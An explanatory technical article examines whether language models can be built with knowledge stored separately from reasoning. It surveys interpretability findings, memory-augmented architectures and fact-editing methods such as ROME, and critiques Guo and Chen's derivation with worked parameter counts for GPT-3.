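# Whether separating stored knowledge from reasoning makes language models easier to interpret, update and scale

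## What do "knowledge" and "reasoning" mean inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Nobody enters facts separately. If a trained model completes "Mary Shelley was born in the year" with 1797, it produces the date using the same weights that give it English grammar and whatever ability it has to follow an argument. Facts that a model can produce this way, without looking anything up, are called its parametric knowledge.

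Since about 2019, some researchers have tried to build models that keep facts in a knowledge store, such as a text database or a table of learned vectors, and use a separate reasoning core to compute with them. This approach assumes that we can distinguish knowledge from reasoning. The extent to which we can depends partly on how a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gets from a question to an answer.

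### One question through a Transformer

A tokenizer splits the *Frankenstein* prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model keeps one vector, called the hidden state, for each token position, and each layer updates it. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: the hidden state at "year" is compared with the hidden states before it, and a weighted mixture of what they contain flows into it. The feed-forward network (FFN, or "MLP" in much of the literature) then processes each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the hidden state and leave what was there in place, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations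 in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the hidden state of position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}, \qquad m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\big(W_I^{\ell}(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big),$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ that of the FFN. Each row of the matrix $W_I$ responds to some pattern in the hidden state, the function $\sigma$ damps the weak responses, and every response that survives adds its own column of $W_F$ to the sum. This is why many researchers describe the FFN as a memory: a pattern goes in, and stored content comes out. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at "year" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It emits one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

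Geva and colleagues studied how language models recall a single fact. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and a similar set for the larger GPT-J, and cut attention links a few layers at a time. They found that early FFNs add many attributes associated with the subject to the representation of its last token ("Music"). Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the final position, and attention in the upper layers selects the attribute that fits. Cutting the links from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The attention heads that selected the attribute often stored subject–attribute pairs in their own weights, so the usual description, in which FFNs store facts and attention moves information between positions, is only roughly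 right.

The *Frankenstein* prompt requires more than this because it doesn't name Mary Shelley. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces such two-step questions through the layers. In the model it examines, the middle entity (here Mary Shelley) has a high probability by layer 5, at the position of the first relation (here "author of"). The final answer's probability begins to rise only above that layer, at the position of the second relation (here "born in"). A layer can use only what lower layers have produced, so the model can answer in a single pass only if it can retrieve the birth year somewhere above the point where Shelley appears. A model can avoid this problem by first writing "The author is Mary Shelley", because the name then becomes input for the next pass. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought.

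### Where recall ends and reasoning begins

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define knowledge retrieval as identifying or recalling relevant information with little or no transformation. They define reasoning as deriving information by combining or transforming what is available, for instance through inference, calculation or comparison. Since "little" is a matter of degree, they treat the two as ends of a continuum and label each of their 24 benchmarks only by the one it mainly requires.

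Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that even a plain fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" is only partly memorised. The model must have learned this specific fact from its training text, but it can use the fact in sentences quite unlike any in that text.

A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying Texas and then recalling that its capital is Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, and found internal features representing Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a parallel shortcut that led more or less directly from Dallas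 to Austin. A model can therefore use reasoning and recall at once to answer the same question, and one that had seen the sentence often enough might use recall alone. The definitions apply to what a given model does with a question, which can't be determined from the question's wording.

Despite this example, two-step inference is not easy for language models when they can't write out the steps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models three birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", so they had all the facts in the prompt and didn't need to recall any. The models then had to complete Bob's birth year without writing out any steps. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.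 No other model did reliably better than chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have succeeded because of its size, its training, or the familiarity of Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are the successes.

Arithmetic in a language model can rely partly on memorised content, so it isn't purely reasoning. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined the last digit using something very like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. This memorised content has general uses, since the same table entry was also active when the model predicted end times in a list of astronomical measurements and when it worked out a journal's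 year of publication from the volume number. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a comparable case in Llama 3.1 8B, where a single addition mechanism handles both "7 + 9" and "two days after Friday".

Measurements by Merullo and colleagues show the continuum. In three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, they removed the weight components most associated with reciting training text, then measured how much of each ability remained.

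| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit damaged mathematics more than factual recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The researchers leave open whether models memorise such problems or whether exact calculation depends on narrow, easily damaged parts of the weights. Anyone who wanted to move memorised material out of a model and keep its reasoning would have to decide which of the two addition belongs to.

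Procedures raise the same difficulty more generally. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which of 5 million training documents most influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there. Those questions depended on documents showing how to do that kind of problem, and a document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with others. Models learn procedures from text, as they do facts, but they learn each procedure from many documents and use it to answer many questions.

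Word meanings are also hard to classify as knowledge or reasoning, because a model needs some notion of birth, mothers and places before it can do anything with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) therefore separates two kinds of knowledge. Common knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, carries over to other contexts and stays in the weights. Specific knowledge, such as his date of birth, the town of Ajaccio and his mother's name, Letizia, does not carry over and can go into a database. This boundary seems more workable, but it means that "separating knowledge" in practice moves only specific knowledge out of the model.

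Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, instead define the two by measurement. They count a model's accuracy when it answers at once as knowledge, and the change in accuracy when it writes out its thinking first as reasoning. Both are simple to compute, but this method counts the silent step from Dallas to Texas as knowledge. It can also give a negative score for reasoning. Qwen 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 53.9% on a general examination when answering at once and 50.0% after thinking, so its reasoning score is minus 3.9 points. The definitions of Wang and colleagues are harder to measure but closer to what the advocates of separation have in mind.

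### The case against keeping both in the same weights

Guo and Chen (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in Transformers*, argue that ordinary models use the same weights for recall and inference, so changing one disturbs the other. They call this problem entanglement.

The first problem is that a model's errors are hard to trace. If a model wrongly gives 1798 as Mary Shelley's birth year, an observer cannot easily tell whether it stored the wrong date, confused her with someone else or combined two facts incorrectly. Proponents argue that a separate store would make the model easier to interpret, because an observer could see which entries it fetched and check them. If the entries were right, the observer could look for the fault in the reasoning core.

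The second complaint is that ordinary models are hard to update. Adding new facts takes further training, which costs money and may damage the model's existing abilities. Zhao and colleagues add that a model needs to see a fact many times to retain it reliably, and that facts are difficult to remove afterwards. In a separated model, an editor would change the entry and leave the core alone.

Separating knowledge from reasoning could also make models easier to scale. Enlarging an ordinary model to hold more facts enlarges all of it, which takes more computation. A separate store of facts could grow while the core stayed the same size. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CO-LMLM* that a model that doesn't have to hold facts can be smaller and train faster, because it has less to learn.

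Guo and Chen present these as conceptual problems and ran no experiments on them. They also concede that a model relying on an external store may perform worse than one trained as a single system.

### Four things that go by the name of separation

Researchers use "decoupling" and "disentangling" to mean at least four different things, and a result about one is often irrelevant to the others.

Some methods separate knowledge from reasoning in the text of the answer. *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to put one special marker before each recalled fact and another before each reasoning step. A reader can then see which passages the model presents as recall. The same weights still produce both, so there is no separate store of knowledge to edit or enlarge.

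Others claim to find a separation in the layers of ordinary models. Yang and colleagues report that knowledge sits mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. If so, this would help someone decide where to intervene, but it would not make either one detachable. The result also fits imperfectly with the recall experiments of Geva and colleagues, in which upper layers did the final extraction of a fact.

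A learned memory table is an actual component of the model. In Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, the last few tokens determine an address in a large table, and the vector stored there feeds into the hidden state. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead gives all layers one shared feed-forward (FFN) memory and treats attention as the part that reasons. Engineers can enlarge a memory table with little extra computation per token. However, the table contains numbers learned in training, so no one can look up "Shelley" in it and correct a date.

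An external readable database allows that. The limited memory language models of Zhao and colleagues look up entries made of an entity, a relation and a value, while Feldman and colleagues use short pieces of ordinary text instead. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the common practice of fetching documents and placing them in the prompt, looks similar, but a RAG model keeps all the knowledge in its parameters and may answer from that instead of from the documents. Training in the limited memory designs discourages the model from memorising the facts it can look up.

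### From retrieval to separation

Several methods for giving language models a separate memory predate the effort to separate knowledge from reasoning. In 2019 Lample and colleagues gave Transformers large learned key-value memories, which compare a query vector with stored keys and return the values of the best matches. kNN-LM, from about the same time, finds stored examples similar to the current text and blends their probabilities into the model's own prediction. In 2020 REALM made retrieval part of training, and RAG supplied retrieved passages while the model was answering. In 2022 RETRO let the model attend to retrieved chunks of text through a separate attention step. Feldman and colleagues observe that most of this work added outside text and left the knowledge in the model's parameters largely intact. Meanwhile, Geva and colleagues had argued that feed-forward networks (FFNs) already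 behave as key-value memories, which suggested that this memory might be separated from the rest of the model. PlugLM tried a version of this in 2023. According to Guo and Chen, it gave all layers one shared knowledge base with the same keys and values.

The designs of 2025 and 2026 aim to separate knowledge from reasoning. Guo and Chen's proposal and the first limited memory models appeared in 2025, followed by Engram in January 2026 and Mobius that August. Large developers have taken up the learned tables in particular. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies tables addressed by short token sequences, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables alone. *Mixture-of-Memories* (October 2026) combines two of the approaches by attaching learned memories to a frozen language model and adding a writable store beside them,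 where new facts take effect without retraining.

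## Does the mathematics show that a Transformer contains a hidden knowledge base?

Of the designs just listed, Guo and Chen's depends most on mathematics. They define a layer that looks up entries in a knowledge store, show that the ordinary FFN is a special case of it, and conclude that every Transformer already retrieves knowledge from a store hidden in its weights. Their algebra is correct for a single layer, but it doesn't support this conclusion about the whole model. If the conclusion were true, separation would be much less risky, because engineers would only be making explicit something models already do. Guo and Chen therefore expect a model with an explicit store, trained as a single system, to perform exactly as well as a standard one.

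### What Guo and Chen ask of a knowledge base

Guo and Chen locate knowledge in the attention matrices as well as in the FFNs. They illustrate entanglement with the word "bank", for which the FFN might encode both a financial institution and the side of a river. The example is imprecise, because each layer applies the same FFN to every token, so no FFN belongs to a single word. Their underlying complaint is that both senses use the same weights, and nothing marks which weights serve which sense.

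Guo and Chen don't think RAG solves the problem. Placing retrieved documents in the prompt mixes them with the user's question, which they call context dilution. Retrieval also happens only once, before the model starts processing the question, so it often supplies too much text or too little. A search on the *Frankenstein* question, for example, might return pages about the novel when the missing fact is its author's birth year. They want every layer to have access to the store.

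Guo and Chen set two requirements for a knowledge base. First, all layers must share it, so that the model needs to store each piece of knowledge only once, different layers can't hold contradictory versions, and engineers can maintain it in one place. Second, each layer must have its own view of the contents, because layers work at different levels of abstraction. Guo and Chen meet both requirements with one table for the whole model and a separate set of learned matrices in each layer for reading it.

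### From attention to the feed-forward formula

Let $H_l$ be the hidden states in layer $l$ after attention, with one row of $d$ numbers for each token position. The knowledge base is a table $E$ with $|E|$ rows, called entries, each of which is a vector of $d_E$ numbers. Layer $l$ has three matrices of its own, called projections, and uses them to compute queries, keys and values:

$$Q_l = H_l W_Q^l, \qquad K_l = E\,W_K^l, \qquad V_l = E\,W_V^l.$$

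The hidden state at "year" therefore yields a query, and each entry yields a key to compare with the query and a value to pass on. Queries and keys have the same length, $d_k$, so the layer can score how well they match. This is called cross-attention because the queries come from one source and the keys and values come from another.

Standard attention would now apply a function called softmax, which turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Every entry would then contribute a little, however irrelevant it was. Guo and Chen replace softmax with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. They also give each entry a threshold, $B^l(E)$, which a small neural network computes from the entry itself, and add a constant vector $b_2^l$ to the output:

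$$C_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{Q_l K_l^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B^l(E)\right)V_l + b_2^l.$$

If an entry has a scaled match score of 5 and a threshold term of −3, the layer adds its value with weight 2. If the score is only 2, the entry contributes nothing. Guo and Chen compare this to an IF–THEN rule that returns the value if the match is good enough. The layer adds the result $C_l$ to the hidden state, as an FFN would.

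The last step is to suppose that $E$ no longer changes. The keys, values and thresholds are then the same for every input, so an engineer can compute them in advance and store the results as ordinary weights:

$$W_1^l = \frac{W_Q^l\,(E\,W_K^l)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad b_1^l = B^l(E), \qquad W_2^l = E\,W_V^l.$$

Substituting these gives

$$C_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(H_l W_1^l + b_1^l\big)\,W_2^l + b_2^l,$$

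which is the formula for a standard FFN with $|E|$ hidden units. The table has disappeared into the weights, a step that Guo and Chen call folding.

They describe the FFN as a "closure" of cross-attention. Programmers use this word for a function that carries some of its inputs inside it. For example, a function that computes a total from a price and a tax rate needs two inputs, but if a programmer fixes the rate at 20%, the resulting function needs only a price. Similarly, cross-attention needs hidden states and a table, and fixing the table leaves a function of the hidden states alone.

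Much of this was already known. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) wrote the FFN as $f(xK^{\top})V$, a key-value memory whose weights, unlike softmax's, need not add up to 1. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) turned the FFN into attention by replacing its ReLU with softmax and dropping the constant terms. They also built models that replaced the FFNs with learned key and value vectors, and found no loss of performance on language modelling benchmarks. Each layer had its own vectors, however. Guo and Chen add a single table $E$ shared by all the layers, but their derivation treats one layer at a time, so it can't show that such a table exists.

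### Does every Transformer have such a table?

Guo and Chen derive FFNs from a model that has a table. To show that standard Transformers contain a hidden table, they would have to start with dozens of independently trained FFNs and find one $E$, with suitable projections, that reproduces them all. Instead, they set the FFN's weights equal to the folded products, without showing that any given set of weights can be split into such products.

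This scheme can exactly reproduce any stack of equally wide FFNs if there is no limit on the size of its parts. If $E$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal, zeros everywhere else, and one row for each hidden unit of the FFN, then $E\,W_V^l = W_V^l$, so each layer can use its original output matrix $W_2^l$ as its value projection. If the keys are as long as the hidden state, the key projection can hold the original input matrix $W_1^l$.

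But this $E$ contains no knowledge. It only numbers the hidden units, so it would be the same table for a model trained on English, a model trained on chess games and an untrained model with random weights. Everything the model has learned is in the projections, which belong to separate layers, and this is the arrangement Guo and Chen wanted to replace. The formula alone can't show that FFNs store knowledge, because it also describes the untrained model, whose FFNs "retrieve" values by matching keys but contain no knowledge.

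$E$ can store information only if it is narrower than the identity matrix, and that limits how the layers can differ. In the extreme case, each entry is a single number. If the table has two entries, 1 and 2, the second entry's value vector is twice the first's in every layer, so both entries push the hidden state in the same direction. In an ordinary FFN, two hidden units can push in different directions, and those directions can change from layer to layer.

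Longer entries loosen this constraint but don't remove it. If we place the value matrices $V_l$ of all the layers side by side, the rank of the combined matrix (its number of linearly independent columns) can't exceed $d_E$. Similarly, the rank of each layer's $W_1^l$ can't exceed the key dimension $d_k$. Separately trained FFNs have neither restriction. A standard Transformer can therefore reproduce any model with a small shared table, but such a model can't reproduce every standard Transformer, so the prediction of "identical performance" doesn't follow.

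Guo and Chen's paper is inconsistent on this point. They write that each layer of a standard Transformer has a different view of the same shared knowledge. Later, they note that a standard Transformer doesn't share the corresponding weights between layers and that sharing them would use parameters more efficiently. A model that saves parameters this way can't represent everything that the larger model can.

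The table is also hard to interpret because the meaning of an entry depends on the projections applied to it. If we multiply $E$ by any invertible matrix, multiply the key and value projections by the inverse, and adjust the threshold network to match, the model behaves exactly as before, although every number in $E$ may have changed. Many different tables can therefore produce the same behavior, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12.

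### The difference in size for GPT-3

Guo and Chen use GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, to illustrate costs, but they don't compare the number of weights in the two designs. The comparison takes only a few multiplications. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, GPT-3 has 96 layers, hidden states of 12,288 numbers and FFNs with four times as many hidden units, or 49,152. Each FFN has two matrices of 12,288 by 49,152, so together they contain

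$$96 \times 2 \times 12{,}288 \times 49{,}152 \approx 116.0 \text{ billion weights.}$$

For the shared design, Guo and Chen suggest keys of 128 numbers and entries as long as the hidden state. A table with 49,152 entries then folds into FFNs of the right width. The model stores the table once, and each layer adds its query, key and value projections:

$$49{,}152 \times 12{,}288 \;+\; 96 \times \big(2 \times 12{,}288 \times 128 + 12{,}288^2\big) \approx 15.4 \text{ billion weights.}$$

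These totals leave out the negligible constant terms and the threshold networks, whose size Guo and Chen don't specify. Even if each threshold network were as large as a value projection, the total would only reach about 30 billion.

| Design, at GPT-3's sizes | Total weights | Learned weights in $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard FFNs | 116.0 billion | no table |
| Shared table, keys of 128 numbers | 15.4 billion | 0.6 billion |
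| Shared table, keys of 12,288 numbers | 44.1 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Identity matrix as table, query projections fixed | 116.0 billion | none |

The shared design has about 100 billion fewer weights to adjust. Short keys explain only part of the gap, since the total would still be 44.1 billion if keys were as long as the hidden state. A bigger problem for Guo and Chen is that, with keys of 128 numbers, the table $E$ contains only 4% of their design's weights, while the layers' value projections contain 94%. If the number of weights is any guide to where a model keeps what it learns, most of the knowledge would still be spread across the layers.

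The count assumes a single attention head, with one set of projections per layer, as the derivation does. Guo and Chen intend to use several heads, but each head would apply its own ReLU to every entry, so folding 96 heads would produce an FFN with 96 times as many hidden units, which isn't the standard FFN either.

None of this proves that the smaller model would perform worse. The extra 100 billion weights may be largely redundant, and some experiments suggest that FFNs duplicate one another. In *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need*, Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in which a single FFN served every layer of the encoder, which reads the source sentence. The decoder, which writes the translation, had no FFNs, yet the models lost only a modest amount of accuracy.

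In *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) merged FFNs in models that were already trained. They paired hidden units in neighbouring layers that responded to the same inputs, averaged the matched FFNs into one, and briefly trained the model again to recover performance. Removing a third of GPT-2's FFNs this way raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 1 point. Performance fell further as they merged more layers. Neighbouring FFNs therefore overlap considerably, but the model still had two-thirds of its original number of distinct FFNs, far more than a single store shared by every layer.

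Results on short keys are less encouraging. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network*, divided FFNs into parallel heads that each worked with 128 numbers, and found that this simple version stopped being competitive once models exceeded about 128 million parameters. They blamed the ratio of hidden units to head size, which rose from 16 in their smallest model to 45 at 1.3 billion parameters. In the GPT-3 example, the ratio would be 384. The comparison is imperfect because these heads also produce outputs of only 128 numbers, whereas Guo and Chen's values have full length.

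Two designs that can express the same functions can also perform differently, because training may lead them to different weights. In the shared design, all 96 layers would update the same table during training. Results from similar changes are mixed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found no loss in performance when they replaced FFNs with attention over learned vectors, but Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this at 128 million and 370 million parameters and found that it did notably worse than an FFN model of equal size. The baselines may explain the disagreement. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared their 2019 models with ReLU networks, while Zhang and colleagues compared their 2025 models with a newer kind of FFN that Guo and Chen's derivation doesn't cover.

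### Gated networks fall outside the derivation

The newer kind is the gated FFN. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making FFNs cheaper to run, gated versions have largely superseded the older ones, and the most widely adopted is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced it. Where the older FFN computes one number for each hidden unit, SwiGLU computes two and multiplies them:

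$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. Guo and Chen's layer has only one match score per entry, so folding can't produce this formula.

Zhang and colleagues extend the attention analogy by giving every hidden unit two keys, one for each factor. Guo and Chen could do the same with a second key projection, and the folding would work as before. However, the result looks less like a lookup, because the second score can be negative, which makes the layer subtract the value instead of adding it. The IF–THEN reading doesn't account for an entry that matches strongly and returns the opposite of what it holds. Adding the second key also doesn't resolve the question of the shared table, since an identity matrix would still fit any stack of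 gated FFNs.

### Comparison with PlugLM and TokenFormer

Guo and Chen set two requirements and argue that earlier designs each fail one, because PlugLM does not give each layer its own view and TokenFormer shares nothing between layers.

By default, only the top layer of PlugLM's 12 layers uses its memory, although they describe the memory as serving all layers. *Decouple knowledge from parameters for plug-and-play language modeling* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) builds this memory from about 14.8 million Wikipedia passages, each with a key and a value that the model computes from the text. In the default setup, the memory replaces the top layer's FFN and the model retrieves the five best matches, while the other 11 layers keep ordinary FFNs.

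They tried replacing every FFN with the shared memory, which comes closest to testing Guo and Chen's first requirement without the second. The scores below are for judging how similar two sentences are, recognising paraphrases and deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model | Similarity | Paraphrase | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | 88.6 | 88.9 | 90.7 |
| Memory in every layer, no FFNs | 86.8 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
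| Memory in the top layer only | about 89 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the lower layers need ordinary weights to capture shallow features of the text. Guo and Chen could reply that those layers did worse because they lacked separate projections. The experiment didn't test separate projections, so its results don't show which explanation is right. They do suggest that a search through Wikipedia passages can't replace everything the FFNs in the lower layers do.

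TokenFormer, by Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), treats a model's parameters as learned key-value pairs. Because the number of pairs is flexible, they could enlarge a model from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters by adding new ones. A new pair whose key starts at zero matches nothing, so the model behaves as before until it is trained further. Guo and Chen are right that this isn't a shared knowledge base, because each layer has its own set of pairs.

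TokenFormer also shows a weakness in Guo and Chen's interpretation of the algebra. Wang and colleagues use the same key-value lookup inside attention, where it computes the queries, keys and values that tokens use to exchange information. Guo and Chen want to keep attention for reasoning. But if a component counts as a knowledge base because its formula matches keys and returns values, then much of TokenFormer's attention is a knowledge base too.

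No one appears to have built Guo and Chen's exact design at scale. The nearest attempt, *Intern-S2-Mobius*, shares one pool of FFN blocks across all layers but has no common table that each layer projects differently.

### What a shared table would cost to run

Guo and Chen estimate the computation and memory that a single layer needs in four versions. A standard FFN needs computation proportional to the number of tokens, the length of the hidden state and the number of hidden units. Cross-attention computed literally needs far more when the table is large, because the layer must first convert every entry into a value. Folding removes that step, making computation proportional to the number of tokens, the hidden-state length and the number of entries, as in an FFN with one hidden unit per entry. In the fourth version, the layer searches for a small set of relevant entries and processes only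 those, but the search adds computation. Memory grows with the number of entries in the second and third versions, and with the number retrieved in the fourth.

The estimate for folding doesn't account for losing the reduction in weights that sharing provides. Folding gives each layer its own finished matrices, so a GPT-3-sized model with 15.4 billion weights would expand to the full 116 billion when it ran.

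A layer can avoid this by adding up the matching entries of $E$ first and then applying the value projection to the sum, an option Guo and Chen don't consider. The result is the same because matrix multiplication allows the regrouping, which also works for the keys. At GPT-3's sizes, this takes about 13% more multiplications than a standard FFN and leaves the shared table intact. A table of 49,152 entries would therefore be practical without folding.

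It is unclear whether 49,152 entries would be enough. GPT-3 has that many hidden units in each of its 96 layers, or 4.7 million altogether, and PlugLM's memory had 14.8 million entries. Guo and Chen take 49,152 as a sign that FFNs compress knowledge heavily, because it is remarkably small compared with everything there is to know about the world, but it counts the units in only one layer. A layer that compared its query with every PlugLM entry would do about 300 times as much computation as a GPT-3 FFN. Large stores are therefore practical only with a search step, which the derivation doesn't cover because folding assumes that every entry is used.

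### What Guo and Chen leave untested

Guo and Chen ran no experiments, arguing that training the table together with the model would merely confirm the equivalence they had proved. But the equivalence fails for any table small enough to be interesting, so the experiment would have been worth running to measure how much accuracy, if any, a model loses when its layers have to share a table.

Guo and Chen ultimately want an external store. They accept that it may make a model slower and less accurate, but argue that the benefits would outweigh this. A jointly trained $E$ wouldn't bring those benefits by itself, because it would be a learned table like Engram's, with no readable facts to correct. They therefore plan to train a second model to convert documents into entries that engineers could edit.

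This plan works only if projections trained on one set of entries also work on entries added later, which Guo and Chen list as an assumption to evaluate. They also leave open what an entry should contain, because they suspect that FFNs store knowledge in complex forms that don't divide neatly into separate items. They present all three promised benefits as future work.

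## Are facts and inference really mixed together in ordinary models?

Guo and Chen assume that recall and inference are entangled. Their algebra can't test this, because the same formula describes an untrained network, so testing it requires experiments on trained models. Separating the two would need a new architecture if they share all their weights. But if trained models already separate them to some extent, engineers might get part of the benefit from existing models, and the case for a new design is weaker.

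Some of these experiments record a model's internal activity during different tasks. They can show that a pattern of activity accompanies recall or reasoning, but not that the model depends on it. Others change part of the model and measure which abilities get worse, which is better evidence of what that part does.

### What the units of a feed-forward network respond to

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* provided the main early evidence that FFNs act as memories. The researchers studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 hidden units in each FFN. They picked 160 of the units' keys at random, found the 25 fragments of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students what those fragments had in common.

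The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television programmes. Keys in the lowest nine layers mostly matched particular wording, while keys in higher layers mostly matched topics.

These patterns are broader than facts. A unit that responds to television programmes detects a topic, and nothing in it corresponds to an entry such as "Mary Shelley, born 1797". The values are also hard to read as stored answers. When the researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens, the top token rarely matched the continuation of the key's best example. The match rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and at most 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would match 0.0004% of the time, so the upper-layer values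 do carry some information about what comes next.

An FFN combines many entries at once. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and the layer's output came from summing their values. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it. Someone who wanted to delete a fact from this model would therefore be unlikely to find one unit that held it.

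The memory view has persisted nonetheless. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the FFN as a knowledge retrieval module, though it calls this only "one interpretation". The sparse autoencoders in its title are extra networks that researchers train to break hidden states into more readable features.

### Finding a fact and changing it

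Matching units to text doesn't show that the model uses those units to recall anything. In 2022, Dai and colleagues identified FFN units that they associated with a particular fact, which they called knowledge neurons. To test whether the model used these units, they turned them up or down and checked whether the model became more or less likely to express the fact.

In the same year Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which looks for the hidden states that carry a fact while the model is answering. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The method takes three passes through the model:

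1. The model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save all the hidden states.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back the saved state at one token position and layer, then let the remaining layers continue from there.

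The tracing effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the third pass minus its probability in the second. If restoring a state recovers the answer, that state contained information the model could use to produce that answer. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, and to study FFNs they restore only the FFN outputs.

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in early-to-middle FFNs and designed an editing method, ROME, to change facts there. ROME treats the FFN's output matrix $W_F$ as a table of associations and adds one new association to it:

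$$W_F' = W_F + u v^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W_F'k = W_F k + u\,(v \cdot k).$$

Here $k$ is the pattern of unit activations that the subject produces. ROME chooses $v$ so that $v \cdot k$ is large for the Space Needle and small for other subjects, and chooses $u$ so that the added output favours the new answer, such as "Rome". The correction changes many weights slightly instead of overwriting one cell. It usually works, and many researchers took this as support for the tracing results, since an edit at the place identified by tracing had changed the fact.

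Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact has to be edited at the layers where tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a falsehood at nine different layers. Tracing located many of the facts well outside the range of layers normally edited, but the edits still succeeded. On a scale where 100% means that the false answer became certain, ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

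At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The scores were so close to the maximum that tracing had little variation left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. They also tried several versions of the editing task. In one, they added noise to the subject, as in tracing, and the edit had to restore the true answer. Tracing did predict success in that version, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

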